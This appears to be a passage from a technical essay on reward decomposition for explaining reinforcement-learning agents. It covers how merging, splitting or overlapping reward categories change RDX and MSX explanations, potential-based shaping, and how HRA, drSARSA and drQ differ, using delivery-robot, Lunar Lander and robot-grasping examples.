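| Move | Treasure | Monster | Sum | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.29 | −0.29 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Left | 0.29 | −2.19 | −1.90 | −2 |
| Up | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Down | 0.28 | −0.26 | 0.02 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues reasonably describe these estimates as accurate, since the sums are close and the large numbers are in the right places. But the treasure estimate is about 0.29 too high on every move, and the monster estimate is 0.19 to 0.30 too low. These errors largely cancel in the total, so training on the total does little to remove them.

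A small error like this can add up over many steps. Suppose the treasure category gets exactly 0.29 too much on every move and the monster category exactly 0.29 too little. The agent can safely reach the treasure in two moves or in five, and reaching it ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the agent takes the short route because getting the treasure sooner is worth 0.059 more. But the long route collects the 0.29 error three more times, so the RDX for the short route would be −0.785 for treasure and +0.844 for monster. These add up to the correct total of 0.059, yet the minimal explanation is that the agent is avoiding the monster, even though the monster is on neither route.

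### Naming the parts

These methods label their outputs only as channel 1 and channel 2, so a person has to look at the agent's behaviour and name them. For the grid, Lu and colleagues sorted R-Mask's masks by hand after each of ten runs so that the first was always the one more related to the treasure. For Gopher, they checked by hand which learned reward was the gopher's.

The channel numbers are arbitrary, so a name given to a channel in one training run doesn't carry over to the channel with the same number in the next. This can make descriptions of the channels confusing. For UpNDown, a driving game, *RD2* links the first channel to jumping on other cars and the second to hitting flags, but a later passage reverses the two. The two passages may refer to different runs.

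A correct channel can still be given the wrong name. In the Seaquest experiment, the researchers variously describe the first channel as being about rescuing divers, refilling oxygen and surviving, but they list only sharks and divers as sources of reward. Oxygen keeps the submarine alive to collect more points, so it affects the channel's value even if the channel gives no reward for refilling it. A user who saw a bar labelled "oxygen" might think the designer had rewarded the agent for refilling its tank.

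Before naming a part, a designer should therefore list the events that add reward to it, with the amounts, instead of relying on a few screenshots or a saliency map. In Gopher, this list would show that the "ground" channel also includes reward for gophers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their interpretations are subjective and leave a user study for later.

Requiring independence sometimes also works against the categories people want. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating an energy pill lets Pacman eat ghosts. Lu and colleagues found that the masks for these two rewards often looked alike, and they suggest this dependence as the reason. But a person might ask whether Pacman goes for the pill for its own points or for the ghosts. Independence makes sense for a split meant to speed up learning. For an explanation, it seems a poor substitute for knowing what the user wants to ask, and a designer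 who has the reward code is probably better off starting from that.

### Asking a language model to rewrite the code

A language model can start from the code as well, and it also names the categories. *TalkToAgent* tests this on a system of four connected water tanks, where an agent controls two pumps. The reward penalises errors in the water levels of the two lower tanks and abrupt changes to the pumps. In the published example, the language model (GPT-4.1 by default) splits the reward into one category for each tank's error and one for the pump changes. This is an easy case, since these are already three separate terms in the formula.

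The system checks the rewritten function mainly by running it. If the code produces an error, another instance of the model reads the error message and suggests a fix, and the first instance tries again, up to a set limit. An "evaluator" model is then supposed to judge whether the code does what the user asked. According to the paper, this check covers rewards as well as policies, but the evaluator's published instructions mention only policies.

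*TalkToAgent* gives no accuracy figure for splitting rewards. It does report that GPT-4.1 picked the correct explanation tool for about 97% of 90 test questions, and it separately counts failures in writing alternative control policies.

Running the code would not catch some obvious mistakes. If the model left out the pump penalty, the function would still run. A designer can catch this by running the old and new functions on the same data and comparing the totals. But the names come in a separate list, so the model could return the two tank errors in one order and their names in the other. The totals would still match, but every explanation would swap the two tanks. To catch that, the designer has to change the water level in one tank and see which named part changes.

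The instructions also ask the model to name each "control objective", which encourages it to name parts after their purpose rather than their trigger. For water tanks, purpose and trigger are nearly the same. But in the highway simulator's reward, the large constant from the rescaling serves no driving objective. A model with these instructions would have to invent an objective for the constant or include it in another category such as speed, and the categories would add up to the original reward either way.

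## Choosing how many categories to use

The designer must enter the number of categories before Grimm and Singh's program can start. A designer who splits a reward by hand also chooses a number, usually without thinking of it as a decision. The number affects the explanation even when the agent stays the same, as in the delivery robot example. The robot's RDX for route A over route B was −2 for parcels, −1 for battery and +5 for collisions.

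### Merging categories

Suppose the designer had counted parcels and collisions together as "service", because customers care about both. Service is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 on route A and 12 − 6 = 6 on route B, so the RDX becomes +3 for service and −1 for battery. The total is still +2, but the RDX no longer shows that the robot is giving up parcels for safety. The robot seems to use a little more battery to give better service, and a manager might well conclude that route A delivers more parcels, when it is in fact the worse route for parcels.

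The table shows this merger alongside some others.

| Categories | RDX | Total disadvantage | MSX⁺ | MSX⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels; battery; collisions | −2, −1, +5 | 3 | Collisions | Parcels |
| Parcels with collisions; battery | +3, −1 | 1 | Parcels with collisions | Battery |
| Parcels with battery; collisions | −3, +5 | 3 | Collisions | Parcels with battery |
| Parcels; battery with collisions | −2, +4 | 2 | Battery with collisions | Parcels |
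| Everything together | +2 | 0 | Empty | Empty |

Merging two entries with the same sign, such as parcels and battery, leaves the total disadvantage unchanged. Merging two entries with opposite signs reduces both the total advantage and the total disadvantage by the magnitude of the smaller entry. This can happen even when a designer merges only penalties with other penalties. Battery use and collisions are both penalties, but their RDX entries have opposite signs because route A is worse on one and better on the other.

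When a category combines two rewards, their differences can cancel completely. Suppose that at another junction the robot prefers route C to route D, with differences of −4 for parcels, +4 for collisions and +1 for battery. Combining parcels and collisions into a "service" category gives a difference of zero, so the chart has no service bar and the robot seems to choose by battery alone. The chart would look the same if the two routes had identical parcels and identical collision risks.

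With separate categories, a designer who is thinking of halving the collision penalty can work out that the difference would become −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, so the robot should switch to route D. They could not work this out from the merged chart. The calculation assumes that the robot's later choices stay the same, which may not be true after retraining. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warn that category values describe only the policy the agent has learned, not the one it would learn with different weights.

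### Splitting categories

Suppose the designer instead divides collisions into five kinds (carts, doors, shelves, walls and workers), each accounting for +1 of the advantage. The longest bar on the chart is then the −2 for parcels, which counts against the route the robot chose.

The disadvantages still total 3, and three advantages of 1 only equal that, so MSX⁺ needs four of the five kinds. Any four would do, and Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties by lexicographic order. If that means alphabetical order, MSX⁺ includes carts, doors, shelves and walls, and leaves out workers.

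No set qualifies as MSX⁻. The disadvantages in MSX⁻ must total more than the just-insufficient advantage, which is 4 − 1 = 3, but all the disadvantages together total exactly 3. If the total were allowed to equal the just-insufficient advantage, MSX⁻ would be {parcels, battery}. Exact ties should be rare among learned values, which have many decimal places, but they can easily occur in small examples with round numbers.

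Splitting a category can lengthen MSX⁺ but never shorten it. If any two categories in the finer split are merged, a set no larger than the finer split's MSX⁺ is still enough to outweigh the total disadvantage. When the two categories have the same sign, the total disadvantage stays the same, and the set still outweighs it after the merged category replaces whichever of the two were in the set. When their signs differ, the set's total falls by no more than the total disadvantage does.

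A short explanation is therefore poor evidence of a good split, because a designer can always get a short one by merging categories. With everything in one category, the robot's MSX is empty, which is supposed to mean that route A is better in every respect. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) discusses the same extreme for a related kind of agent, which predicts features of its future and computes Q-values from them. They write that a single feature equal to the reward would be enough for the agent to learn from, but that it "does not support explainability".

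### Shaping in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards for velocity and distance dominated the MSX near the landing pad in Lunar Lander, but this result also depended on how finely they split the reward. The standard reward has five parts: a crash penalty, a safe-landing bonus, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel, and shaping. They divided shaping into four, giving eight categories in total. They write that the true reward "hardly has an influence on the decisions", but give no figures for how often this was so. Both learning methods that managed to land showed the pattern.

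Fewer categories might have been enough to notice it. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the task with separate rewards, has only four: crashing or landing, all shaping combined, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. The table below applies three ways of splitting the reward to one hypothetical decision, using invented numbers that reproduce the pattern Juozapaitis and colleagues describe.

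| Split | RDX for firing the main engine over doing nothing | MSX⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Eight categories | Velocity +6, distance +4, angle −5, legs 0, crash +1, safe landing +1, main engine −2, side engines 0 | Velocity, distance |
| Four categories | Shaping +5, crash or landing +2, main engine −2, side engines 0 | Shaping |
| Three categories, with shaping counted under landing | Landing +7, main engine −2, side engines 0 | Landing |

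The four-category chart still shows that shaping outweighs the reward for landing, but not which kind of shaping is responsible or that firing the engine has a large disadvantage for the rocket's angle. The three-category chart makes it look as if the rocket fires its engine only to land, even though 5 of the 7 "landing" points come from shaping. Merging shaping with landing is misleading here even though their totals have the same sign and so don't cancel.

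MacGlashan and colleagues later found something similar with a different learning algorithm and nine categories, including one for each leg. They measured a category's influence by removing it from the total and calculating how much the agent's best small adjustment to its action would change. A category can have a large value but almost no influence if its reward is about the same whatever the agent does. On average across ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout, and the researchers suggest the agent may rely on them too much.

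Several other categories never had much influence, and the researchers say they might be unnecessary. But a category's influence also depends on how the reward is divided. If touching down with either leg matters equally, a single "legs" category could have twice the influence of "left leg" or "right leg" alone.

Shaping was likely to be important in this task. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, an episode is solved if it scores at least 200 points, but a safe landing earns only 100. Using fuel only subtracts points, so a solved episode must get at least 100 points from shaping.

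A small crash bar also doesn't mean that the agent would land just as well without the crash penalty. The RDX compares two actions for a single step, after which the agent returns to its usual policy. If the agent can correct a mistake on the next step, doing nothing for one step barely changes the risk of a crash, while the shaping reward for velocity changes immediately. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the crash penalty had a strong influence early in training and a weaker one later, which they interpret as the agent first learning not to crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues were still right to flag the result, because a designer should know when shaping rewards determine most individual choices.

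### From nine categories to one per state

In the fruit-collecting task, Erwig and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent chose its direction to avoid lightning, and which fruit it was heading for. Two categories, "fruit" and "lightning", would be enough to answer the first question. Answering the second requires a separate category for each of the eight fruit locations, which makes nine categories including lightning.

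The extra detail barely lengthened the short explanations. MSX⁺ could have contained up to eight categories, but one was usually enough. The full RDX still has nine bars, though, and a user has to look at those to see what the agent gives up.

Erwig and colleagues contrast this with a much finer split. They say *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) in effect gave every state its own reward category, which limits its approach to problems with few states. If the delivery robot had 100 positions, 10 battery levels and 4 possible loads, it would have 4,000 categories, and its collision advantage of 5 could be spread over hundreds of them.

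The description fits only the basic version of Khan and colleagues' method. There, the value of a policy is a sum with one term per state, each term being the expected number of visits to that state (with later visits counting for less) multiplied by its reward. For larger problems, they group together all the states that give the same value of the same part of the reward. They tried this on two tasks:

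| Task | States | Terms | Terms needed in an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising students on courses | 117.4 million | 4 | 1 in 134 cases, 2 in 48 |
| Prompting a person with dementia to wash their hands | 207,360 | 19 | 2 to 6 in 382 cases |

The number of terms depends on the reward, not on the number of states. The explanations were short, although they had to justify the chosen action against every alternative even if all omitted terms took their worst possible values.

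Close decisions also tended to need longer explanations. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best one when the explanation needed only one term, and 81% as much when it needed two. The trend was less regular in handwashing. A designer who sees a long explanation should therefore check whether the decision was close before attributing its length to the number of categories.

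Splitting a reward into more categories can't add information that the reward leaves out. In a study by Khan and colleagues, 37 computer science students each rated three of the course explanations and wanted extra information in 69% of cases. They mostly wanted the model to include their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. The reward covered only degree requirements, so finer categories could not have added these factors.

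### Completeness against overload

Merging categories may hide a trade-off, but splitting them gives the user more to read. Lin, Lam and Fern expect that an explanation with many features "will likely overwhelm users", and Juozapaitis and colleagues have the same worry about the RDX. Only tests with users can show how many categories are too many. Both groups use the MSX to shorten the list, but it only selects from the existing categories, so it can't reveal a trade-off hidden by merging.

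There is some evidence against shortening explanations too readily. The user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete explanations of an agent's policy with contrastive ones, which describe how the policy differs from something else. Participants often preferred the complete explanations and never did worse with them, at least when they were a reasonable size. The study tested policy explanations, not reward charts, so it only weakly supports showing every bar in a chart of, say, six.

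A finer split does not always tell the user more. In their Lunar Lander experiments, Lin, Lam and Fern trained one agent on features that divided each continuous quantity, such as velocity, into eight equal ranges. They did this to show that an agent could learn this way, but for the explanations they used the change in each quantity instead, because the ranges had no intuitive meaning.

### Splitting for learning, grouping for display

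Categories are much easier to merge after training than to split. Adding the robot's separate values for parcels and collisions gives the value of "service". But if the robot has learned only a value for service, nobody can recover the two parts from it, and the designer has to revise the reward code and learn new category values. This favours learning a fine split and grouping the categories afterwards, although learning more values is harder for the agent.

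*Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Erwig and Kumar, 2022) takes this approach to decisions that weigh several criteria, such as which car to buy. Its method keeps the detailed values throughout the calculation and merges or filters them only to produce the explanation. In the paper's example, a BMW beats a Honda by 0.07 on safety and 0.03 on comfort, and loses by 0.03 on fuel efficiency and 0.01 on price. The BMW's safety advantage alone outweighs both disadvantages. Grouping price with fuel efficiency as "cost" would give −0.04, which still shows the Honda's advantage because the Honda is better on both. Grouping price with safety would give +0.06, which would hide the BMW's higher price.

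A reasonable working rule is to split a reward category if its parts can have opposite signs in an RDX or serve different purposes, and to group categories only for display.

The designer can check the signs by recording the RDX for many states and pairs of actions. For each proposed group, the share of the detail that cancels is

cancelled share = 1 − |sum of the entries| / sum of their sizes

For parcels and collisions on routes A and B, this is 1 − 3/7, or about 57%. On routes C and D it is 100%, and for the five kinds of collision it is 0%. If a group often has a high share, its members should stay separate. If the chart has no room for that, it can show the group's positive and negative totals side by side, with +5 and −2 under "service" instead of a single +3.

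Calculations of this kind cannot show whether two rewards serve different purposes. Shaping and landing rewards could have the same sign in every decision and still belong in different categories, because the designer wants to know which one the agent's choices depend on.

A designer who followed the rule about signs literally would never stop splitting categories. The robot's +5 for collisions might consist of +8 in the east corridor and −3 in the west corridor. It could also be split by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides each category's value according to how many steps ahead the agent expects the reward. Three categories and 20 steps would give 60 numbers for each action.

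A designer should separate categories only when someone would act on the difference. Collisions with workers should have their own category because a manager would respond to them differently than to collisions with walls, even if the robot loses the same number of points for both. Collisions with carts, doors and shelves can probably share a category. Separating collisions in the east and west corridors is useful only if the location would change someone's response, for example because one corridor is next to a hospital ward.

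The designer should also choose the display groups before looking at particular decisions, because the grouping can change the short explanation. With all five kinds of collision in one group, the robot's MSX⁺ is {collisions} again, and a user who opens that bar can see that workers account for 1 of the 5 points.

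## When categories overlap

In most of the examples so far, each reward had one obvious category. Some rewards could go into either of two categories, though, and some categories affect each other even when every reward has a clear place. Overlap takes three forms:

- One event fits two categories. When the delivery robot hits a shelf and breaks a parcel, the lost points could count under collisions or under parcels.
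- One category pays only if another category's condition holds. A landing drone might earn points for a coloured surface only if the surface is also flat.
- Two categories have separate triggers but rise and fall together. A lunar lander usually sets down both legs at about the same time, so it usually collects the rewards for its left and right legs together.

### A parcel damaged in a collision

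The delivery robot preferred route A to route B with an RDX of −2 for parcels, −1 for battery and +5 for collisions. Suppose the robot loses points in a collision only when a parcel breaks. Naming each category after its trigger doesn't settle where those points belong, because the trigger is both a collision and a broken parcel. The designer could count the points under parcels, under collisions, or half under each.

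| Where the damage counts | Parcels | Battery | Collisions | Sum | MSX⁺ | MSX⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −2 | −1 | +5 | +2 | Collisions | Parcels |
| Half under each | +0.5 | −1 | +2.5 | +2 | Collisions | Battery |
| Parcels | +3 | −1 | 0 | +2 | Parcels | Battery |

Every row has the same robot, policy and total. In the first row, the short explanation is that the robot takes route A to avoid collisions, despite doing worse on parcels. In the last row, the explanation is that it takes route A for the parcels, despite using more battery.

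The last row has the same non-zero numbers as the earlier chart that merged parcels and collisions into "service", but it is easier to misread. A reader can guess that "service" combines several things. In the last row, the combined number is still labelled "parcels", and the zero for collisions suggests that the two routes are equally safe, although the robot expects to break far more on route B.

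### Why behaviour can't single out one split

Moving any reward from one category to another can change the explanation in the same way. Take two categories, 1 and 2, and any function u(s, a) that gives an amount of reward for each state and action. Add u to the first category and subtract it from the second:

R₁′ = R₁ + u

R₂′ = R₂ − u

The next steps don't come from a published proof, but they need only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The total reward R hasn't changed, so the Q-values and the policy haven't either. Let U(s, a) be the discounted sum of u that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The category values become Q₁ + U and Q₂ − U, so the RDX entries for a₁ over a₂ become

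Δ₁′ = Δ₁ + [U(s, a₁) − U(s, a₂)]

Δ₂′ = Δ₂ − [U(s, a₁) − U(s, a₂)]

For the robot, category 1 is parcels, category 2 is collisions and u is the negative reward for damage. The expected reward from damage is −1 on route A and −6 on route B, so the bracket equals −1 − (−6) = 5. The value for parcels therefore changes from −2 to +3, and the value for collisions from +5 to 0.

This assumes exact category values. A neural network that learns from a different split may make different errors, which could change its behaviour slightly.

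In principle, some split will produce any chart whose bars add up correctly. To get a particular U, which must be zero once an episode is over, the designer can set

u(s, a) = U(s, a) − γ × (the average of U(s′, a′))

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The expected discounted sum of this u is exactly U. There is therefore a split in which the robot's RDX is 0 for parcels, +2 for battery and 0 for collisions, so that the robot seems to take route A only to save battery, even though route A uses more of it. The assignment rule would have to move other rewards into "battery" by amounts that depend on the route, and nobody would choose that name for the result. Sensible names rule out most of these splits, but they don't rule out either place for a damaged parcel.

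*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) studies the related problem of how much one can learn about a total reward function from data such as an expert's behaviour. Two reward functions may lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. Splitting the reward into categories adds a further ambiguity, because even knowing the total reward for every state and action isn't enough to work out the split. The robot's routes, returns and Q-values depend only on the total, so we can't use them to choose between rows of the damage table.

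Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity does no harm if every candidate gives the same result in the intended use. By that standard, the ambiguity of a split is harmless for choosing actions, because the robot takes route A in every row, but not for explaining them, because the reasons differ between rows.

### Shaping rewards that leave the RDX unchanged

For one kind of reward, the designer's choice of category makes no difference to the RDX. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, sought shaping rewards that guide an agent without changing which policy is best. Careless shaping can easily change the best policy. Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on their paper with the same title, quotes an earlier experiment with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it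 for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng and colleagues' solution starts from a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for each state. For a bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the potential difference

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding away from the goal now costs points, so the agent can't profit from going in circles. Over two steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

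[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state's potential cancels. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the sum for N steps as γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the episode never ends, because a discount factor below 1 and a bounded potential make the first term shrink to zero. −Φ(s₀) is the same for every action because s₀ is the state in which the agent makes its choice. As Klassen notes, this shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s), whatever policy the agent follows.

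Ng and colleagues' theorem is about adding shaping to the total reward, whereas moving a potential difference from one category to another leaves the total unchanged. The sum above still gives the effect of the move. If u is a potential difference, then U(s, a) = −Φ(s) for every action, so the bracket in the RDX formula is zero. The move therefore changes the category values without changing their differences between actions.

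For example, suppose the designer adds a progress reward to the delivery robot's original reward. The potential is minus the distance to the depot, where every episode ends. The junction is 4 units from the depot, so the progress reward from there is worth 4 points on either route. It could count under parcels, because the robot delivers them to the depot, or under battery, because the charger is there.

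| | Parcels | Battery | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, progress under parcels | 14 | −3 | −1 | 10 |
| Route B, progress under parcels | 16 | −2 | −6 | 8 |
| Route A, progress under battery | 10 | +1 | −1 | 10 |
| Route B, progress under battery | 12 | +2 | −6 | 8 |

The RDX is −2, −1 and +5 in both cases, so two designers who disagree about where progress belongs will still explain the choice the same way. But their charts of category values for a single route will differ. With progress under battery, the chart seems to show an expected gain from battery use, although using the battery only loses the robot points.

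A category made up entirely of potential differences therefore also has an RDX of zero for every pair of actions. But Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards dominated the MSX near the landing pad in Lunar Lander. If the agent's category values were accurate, those shaping rewards can't have been exact potential differences with a potential of zero at the end of the episode.

Even small departures are enough to stop the exception from holding. A designer who leaves out γ and writes the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s) adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. With γ = 0.99, the added term is 1% of the potential, and its sum over an episode can depend on the route.

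A potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode can have a much larger effect. In an example from Grześ, an agent starts in a state with a potential of zero and can finish in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, adding the potential difference to the total reward makes the first state worth 100 + 9 = 109 and the second worth 900, so the agent chooses the second even though only the first gives a reward.

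If the designer instead adds the potential difference to one category and subtracts it from another, the agent still goes to the right state, but its RDX for doing so changes by 9 − 900 = −891 in one category and +891 in the other. The agent then seems to give up a large amount of reward in the first category, but this apparent loss comes entirely from the split. Grześ adds that when a time limit ends an episode, the state where it stops also counts as a final state, so the potential must be zero there too.

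Potential differences are essentially the only exception. If moving u leaves the RDX unchanged for every pair of actions in every state, then U can't depend on the action, so it must equal −Φ(s) for some function Φ. Putting that into the earlier formula for u gives

u(s, a) = γ × (the average of Φ(s′)) − Φ(s)

In other words, u is a potential difference on average. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly proves that, for total rewards, the differences in value between actions determine the reward except for potential differences and changes that leave every action's average reward the same. The penalty for damaged parcels is neither of these, because the robot expects to lose more points to damage on route B than on route A.

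### Points for colour only if the surface is flat

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, assume that categories don't overlap. Their system, X-QMap, explains a robot's choices by the properties of objects, such as colour and shape. For each property, a neural network estimates a category value for every pixel in an overhead image. The robot adds up the values at each pixel and acts where the sum is highest, for example by landing there. The paper describes the total reward as the sum of "independent sub-rewards", each normally 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

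In one of their two tasks, a simulated flying robot looks for a place to land among blocks. It earns 1 point if the surface is flat, meaning within 5 degrees of horizontal, and another point if the surface is "also coloured", meaning any colour except grey. The word "also" could introduce the next reward on the list, or it could mean that colour earns a point only on flat surfaces. The two readings differ only for coloured surfaces that aren't flat, which earn 1 point under the first reading and none under the second.

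| Surface | Flatness | Colour, if it pays anywhere | Colour, if it pays only on flat surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and coloured | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat and grey | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sloping and coloured | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sloping and grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reading is more likely because it fits the general definition and the paper's other task. In that task, a robot arm picks up cubes and bowls, and it earns points for colour when it grabs "any object", even one of the wrong shape. The description of the landing task doesn't settle the matter, but checking the reward code would, as would landing the robot on a red slope to see whether it gets the point.

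The answer changes what the bars mean. Suppose the robot chooses a flat red surface over a sloping red one, and we count only the immediate reward. If the robot gets the colour reward on any red surface, the RDX is +1 for flatness and 0 for colour. If it gets the colour reward only on flat red surfaces, the RDX is +1 for both. In the second case, one of Lu and colleagues' text templates would produce the explanation that the robot chose the surface for its flatness and its colour, and a user would reasonably assume that the rejected surface was grey, although both surfaces are the same red.

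Unlike the two ways of counting damaged parcels, these give different total rewards, so we can distinguish them by the robot's behaviour. Given a choice between a red slope and a flat grey surface, a robot that earns points for any coloured surface has no preference, because each is worth 1 point, while a robot that earns them only on flat surfaces chooses the grey one.

Once the designer knows that the second point is given only for a surface that is both flat and coloured, they have to decide which category to count it under, as with the broken parcel. If it counts under colour, the RDX for choosing the flat red surface over the sloping red one is +1 for flatness and +1 for colour. If it counts under flatness, the RDX is +2 for flatness and 0 for colour. If it has its own category, the RDX is +1 for flatness, 0 for colour and +1 for "flat and coloured". The last option is the clearest because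 it shows that colour alone made no difference.

Tasks often need conditional rewards, although a designer could avoid them. In the grasping task, the robot gets 1 point for the shape of a cube and 0 for that of a bowl. It also gets between 0 and 1 for colour, according to the colour's place in the rainbow, with 1/5 for orange. If the scale runs evenly from 0 for red to 1 for purple, a red cube and a purple bowl each bring an immediate reward of 1 point, even though the robot is supposed to collect cubes. Rewarding colour only on cubes would fix this, but the sub-rewards would no longer be independent.

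A condition can also concern an earlier event, as when Pacman has to eat a power pill before it can earn points for ghosts.

### Categories that rise and fall together

Two categories can be closely linked even if every event clearly belongs to only one of them. MacGlashan and colleagues gave each leg of the lunar lander its own shaping reward. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, firing the main engine scores +3 for the left leg, +3 for the right leg and −2 for fuel. Either leg alone outweighs the fuel, and alphabetical order breaks the tie, so MSX⁺ is {left leg}. The category values are correct, but a reader may well think that the left leg matters more than the right.

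Removing one category at a time can also be misleading. Without the left-leg reward, the advantage of firing the engine is 3 − 2 = +1, so the lander still fires it. The same is true without the right-leg reward, so neither reward seems to matter to the choice. But without both, the advantage is −2 and the lander does nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues' measure of influence also removes one category at a time, so it could give two such categories low scores even if the agent's action depends heavily on the two together.

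Categories often move together because they share a cause that has no category of its own. In the grasping task, the robot earns points for shape and colour only if it manages to pick the object up. Suppose that it can choose between two blue cubes, each worth 1 point for shape and 0.8 for colour, with a 90% chance of picking up the first and a 50% chance of picking up the second. Ignoring later rewards, the RDX for the first cube is

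shape: 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.40

colour: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.32

The chart shows shape and colour as the reasons the robot prefers the first cube, but the cubes have the same shape and colour. The robot prefers the first cube because that cube is easier to grasp.

In a similar example from the paper, the robot selects a blue cube with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape over another blue cube with values of 0.577 and 0.426. The selected cube's shape value is 0.09 higher, although both objects are cubes. The difference could come from a better chance of grasping the selected cube, differences in later rewards or errors in the learned values, and the two bars can't show which.

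Categories can also move together because one event ends the episode, as a crash does in the highway example.

Giving each event its own category doesn't solve this problem, because the events are already separate. An algorithm that searches for independent categories, such as Grimm and Singh's, may not find ones that help a reader. In language-model training, where several attributes of an answer may also improve together, *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) argues that handling reward components separately does little harm when they are nearly uncorrelated. For an explanation, the simplest fix is often to show linked categories side by side and state that they usually change together. A reader can then treat the two leg bars as one reason to fire the engine.

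### Does a fixed rule solve the problem?

A designer could reply that none of this matters as long as the assignment rule is fixed and everyone can read it. If the rule counts parcel damage under collisions, the collision bar is exactly the expected discounted sum of every reward the rule assigns to collisions. The learning rule that Juozapaitis and colleagues proved correct for table-based agents works for any category rewards. It would converge to −2, −1 and +5 under one assignment rule and to +3, −1 and 0 under the other.

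This reply is right about the numbers, since both charts are accurate and neither designer has made a mistake. With a fixed rule, two people who explain the same decision will also get the same chart, and they can compare robots trained on the same reward. If the designer publishes the rule before looking at any decisions, nobody can move the damage to whichever category makes a particular decision look better.

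But it doesn't settle which rule to publish, or ensure that readers will interpret the bars correctly. Someone who sees "parcels +3" will probably conclude that route A delivers more parcels, unless the bar is labeled as including damage. It also can't settle whether the robot takes route A because of collisions or because of parcels, since breaking a parcel in a collision falls into both categories and the robot's choice depends only on the total.

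A more useful question is what the robot would do if damage cost it nothing. As with the merged "service" category, nobody can work this out from a chart that counts damage under parcels. The designer should therefore give the disputed reward its own category:

| Parcels delivered | Battery | Other collision costs | Parcels damaged in collisions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 | +5 | +2 |

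Readers can add damage to the first bar if they think of it as a parcel problem, or to the third if they think of it as a safety problem.

Giving every possible combination its own category would soon become impractical. Three properties have four combinations of two or more, and six have 57. Separate categories make sense mainly for combinations that the reward function assigns reward to, when that reward is large enough to change the short explanation.

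Adding up the bars is still worthwhile because it catches arithmetic errors. Lu and colleagues give a language model the values for the two blue cubes and an RDX of −0.02 for colour and −0.09 for shape. Those entries add up to −0.11, but the selected cube's total is 0.07 higher than the other's. The shape entry has the wrong sign. However, both charts for the damaged parcels would pass this check.

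## Learning a value for each category

The agent has to learn a value for each category, and some learning rules produce wrong values. The resulting chart can then be misleading even if the designer chose good categories and published a clear assignment rule. Under one widely used learning rule, the choice of categories can also change what the agent does.

### Three update rules

An agent learns its Q-values one step at a time. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r_c in category c and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q_c(s, a) a little towards a target:

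target = r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a′)

The second term is the agent's current estimate of the reward still to come, and it depends on which next action, a′, the calculation uses. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules that differ only in this choice.

| Rule | Next action used in the update | Whose future the category value describes |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The one with the highest value in category c alone | An agent that pursues only category c |
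| drSARSA | The one the agent takes next while still exploring | The agent during training, random actions included |
| drQ | The one with the highest total across all categories | The trained agent |

HRA is the Hybrid Reward Architecture of van Seijen and colleagues. drSARSA applies SARSA, a standard learning method, to each category, as Russell and Zimdars did with their subagents. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from a method for teams of cooperating agents. Under all three rules, the trained agent adds up the category values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

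### Gold, treasure or waiting

Suppose an agent can take gold worth 10 points, take a treasure worth 15, or wait. Taking either prize ends the episode, while waiting earns nothing and leaves the agent where it was. The reward categories are gold and treasure, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The best choice is to take the treasure.

Under HRA, the gold value of waiting is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, because the best next action for gold is to take the gold. Likewise, the treasure value of waiting is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. The total is 24.75, which counts both prizes although the agent can only get one. Taking the treasure is worth only 15, so the agent waits. It then faces the same choice again, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

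| Rule | Waiting: gold | Waiting: treasure | Waiting: total | What the trained agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9.90 | 14.85 | 24.75 | Waits forever |
| HRA, one merged category | – | – | 14.85 | Takes the treasure |
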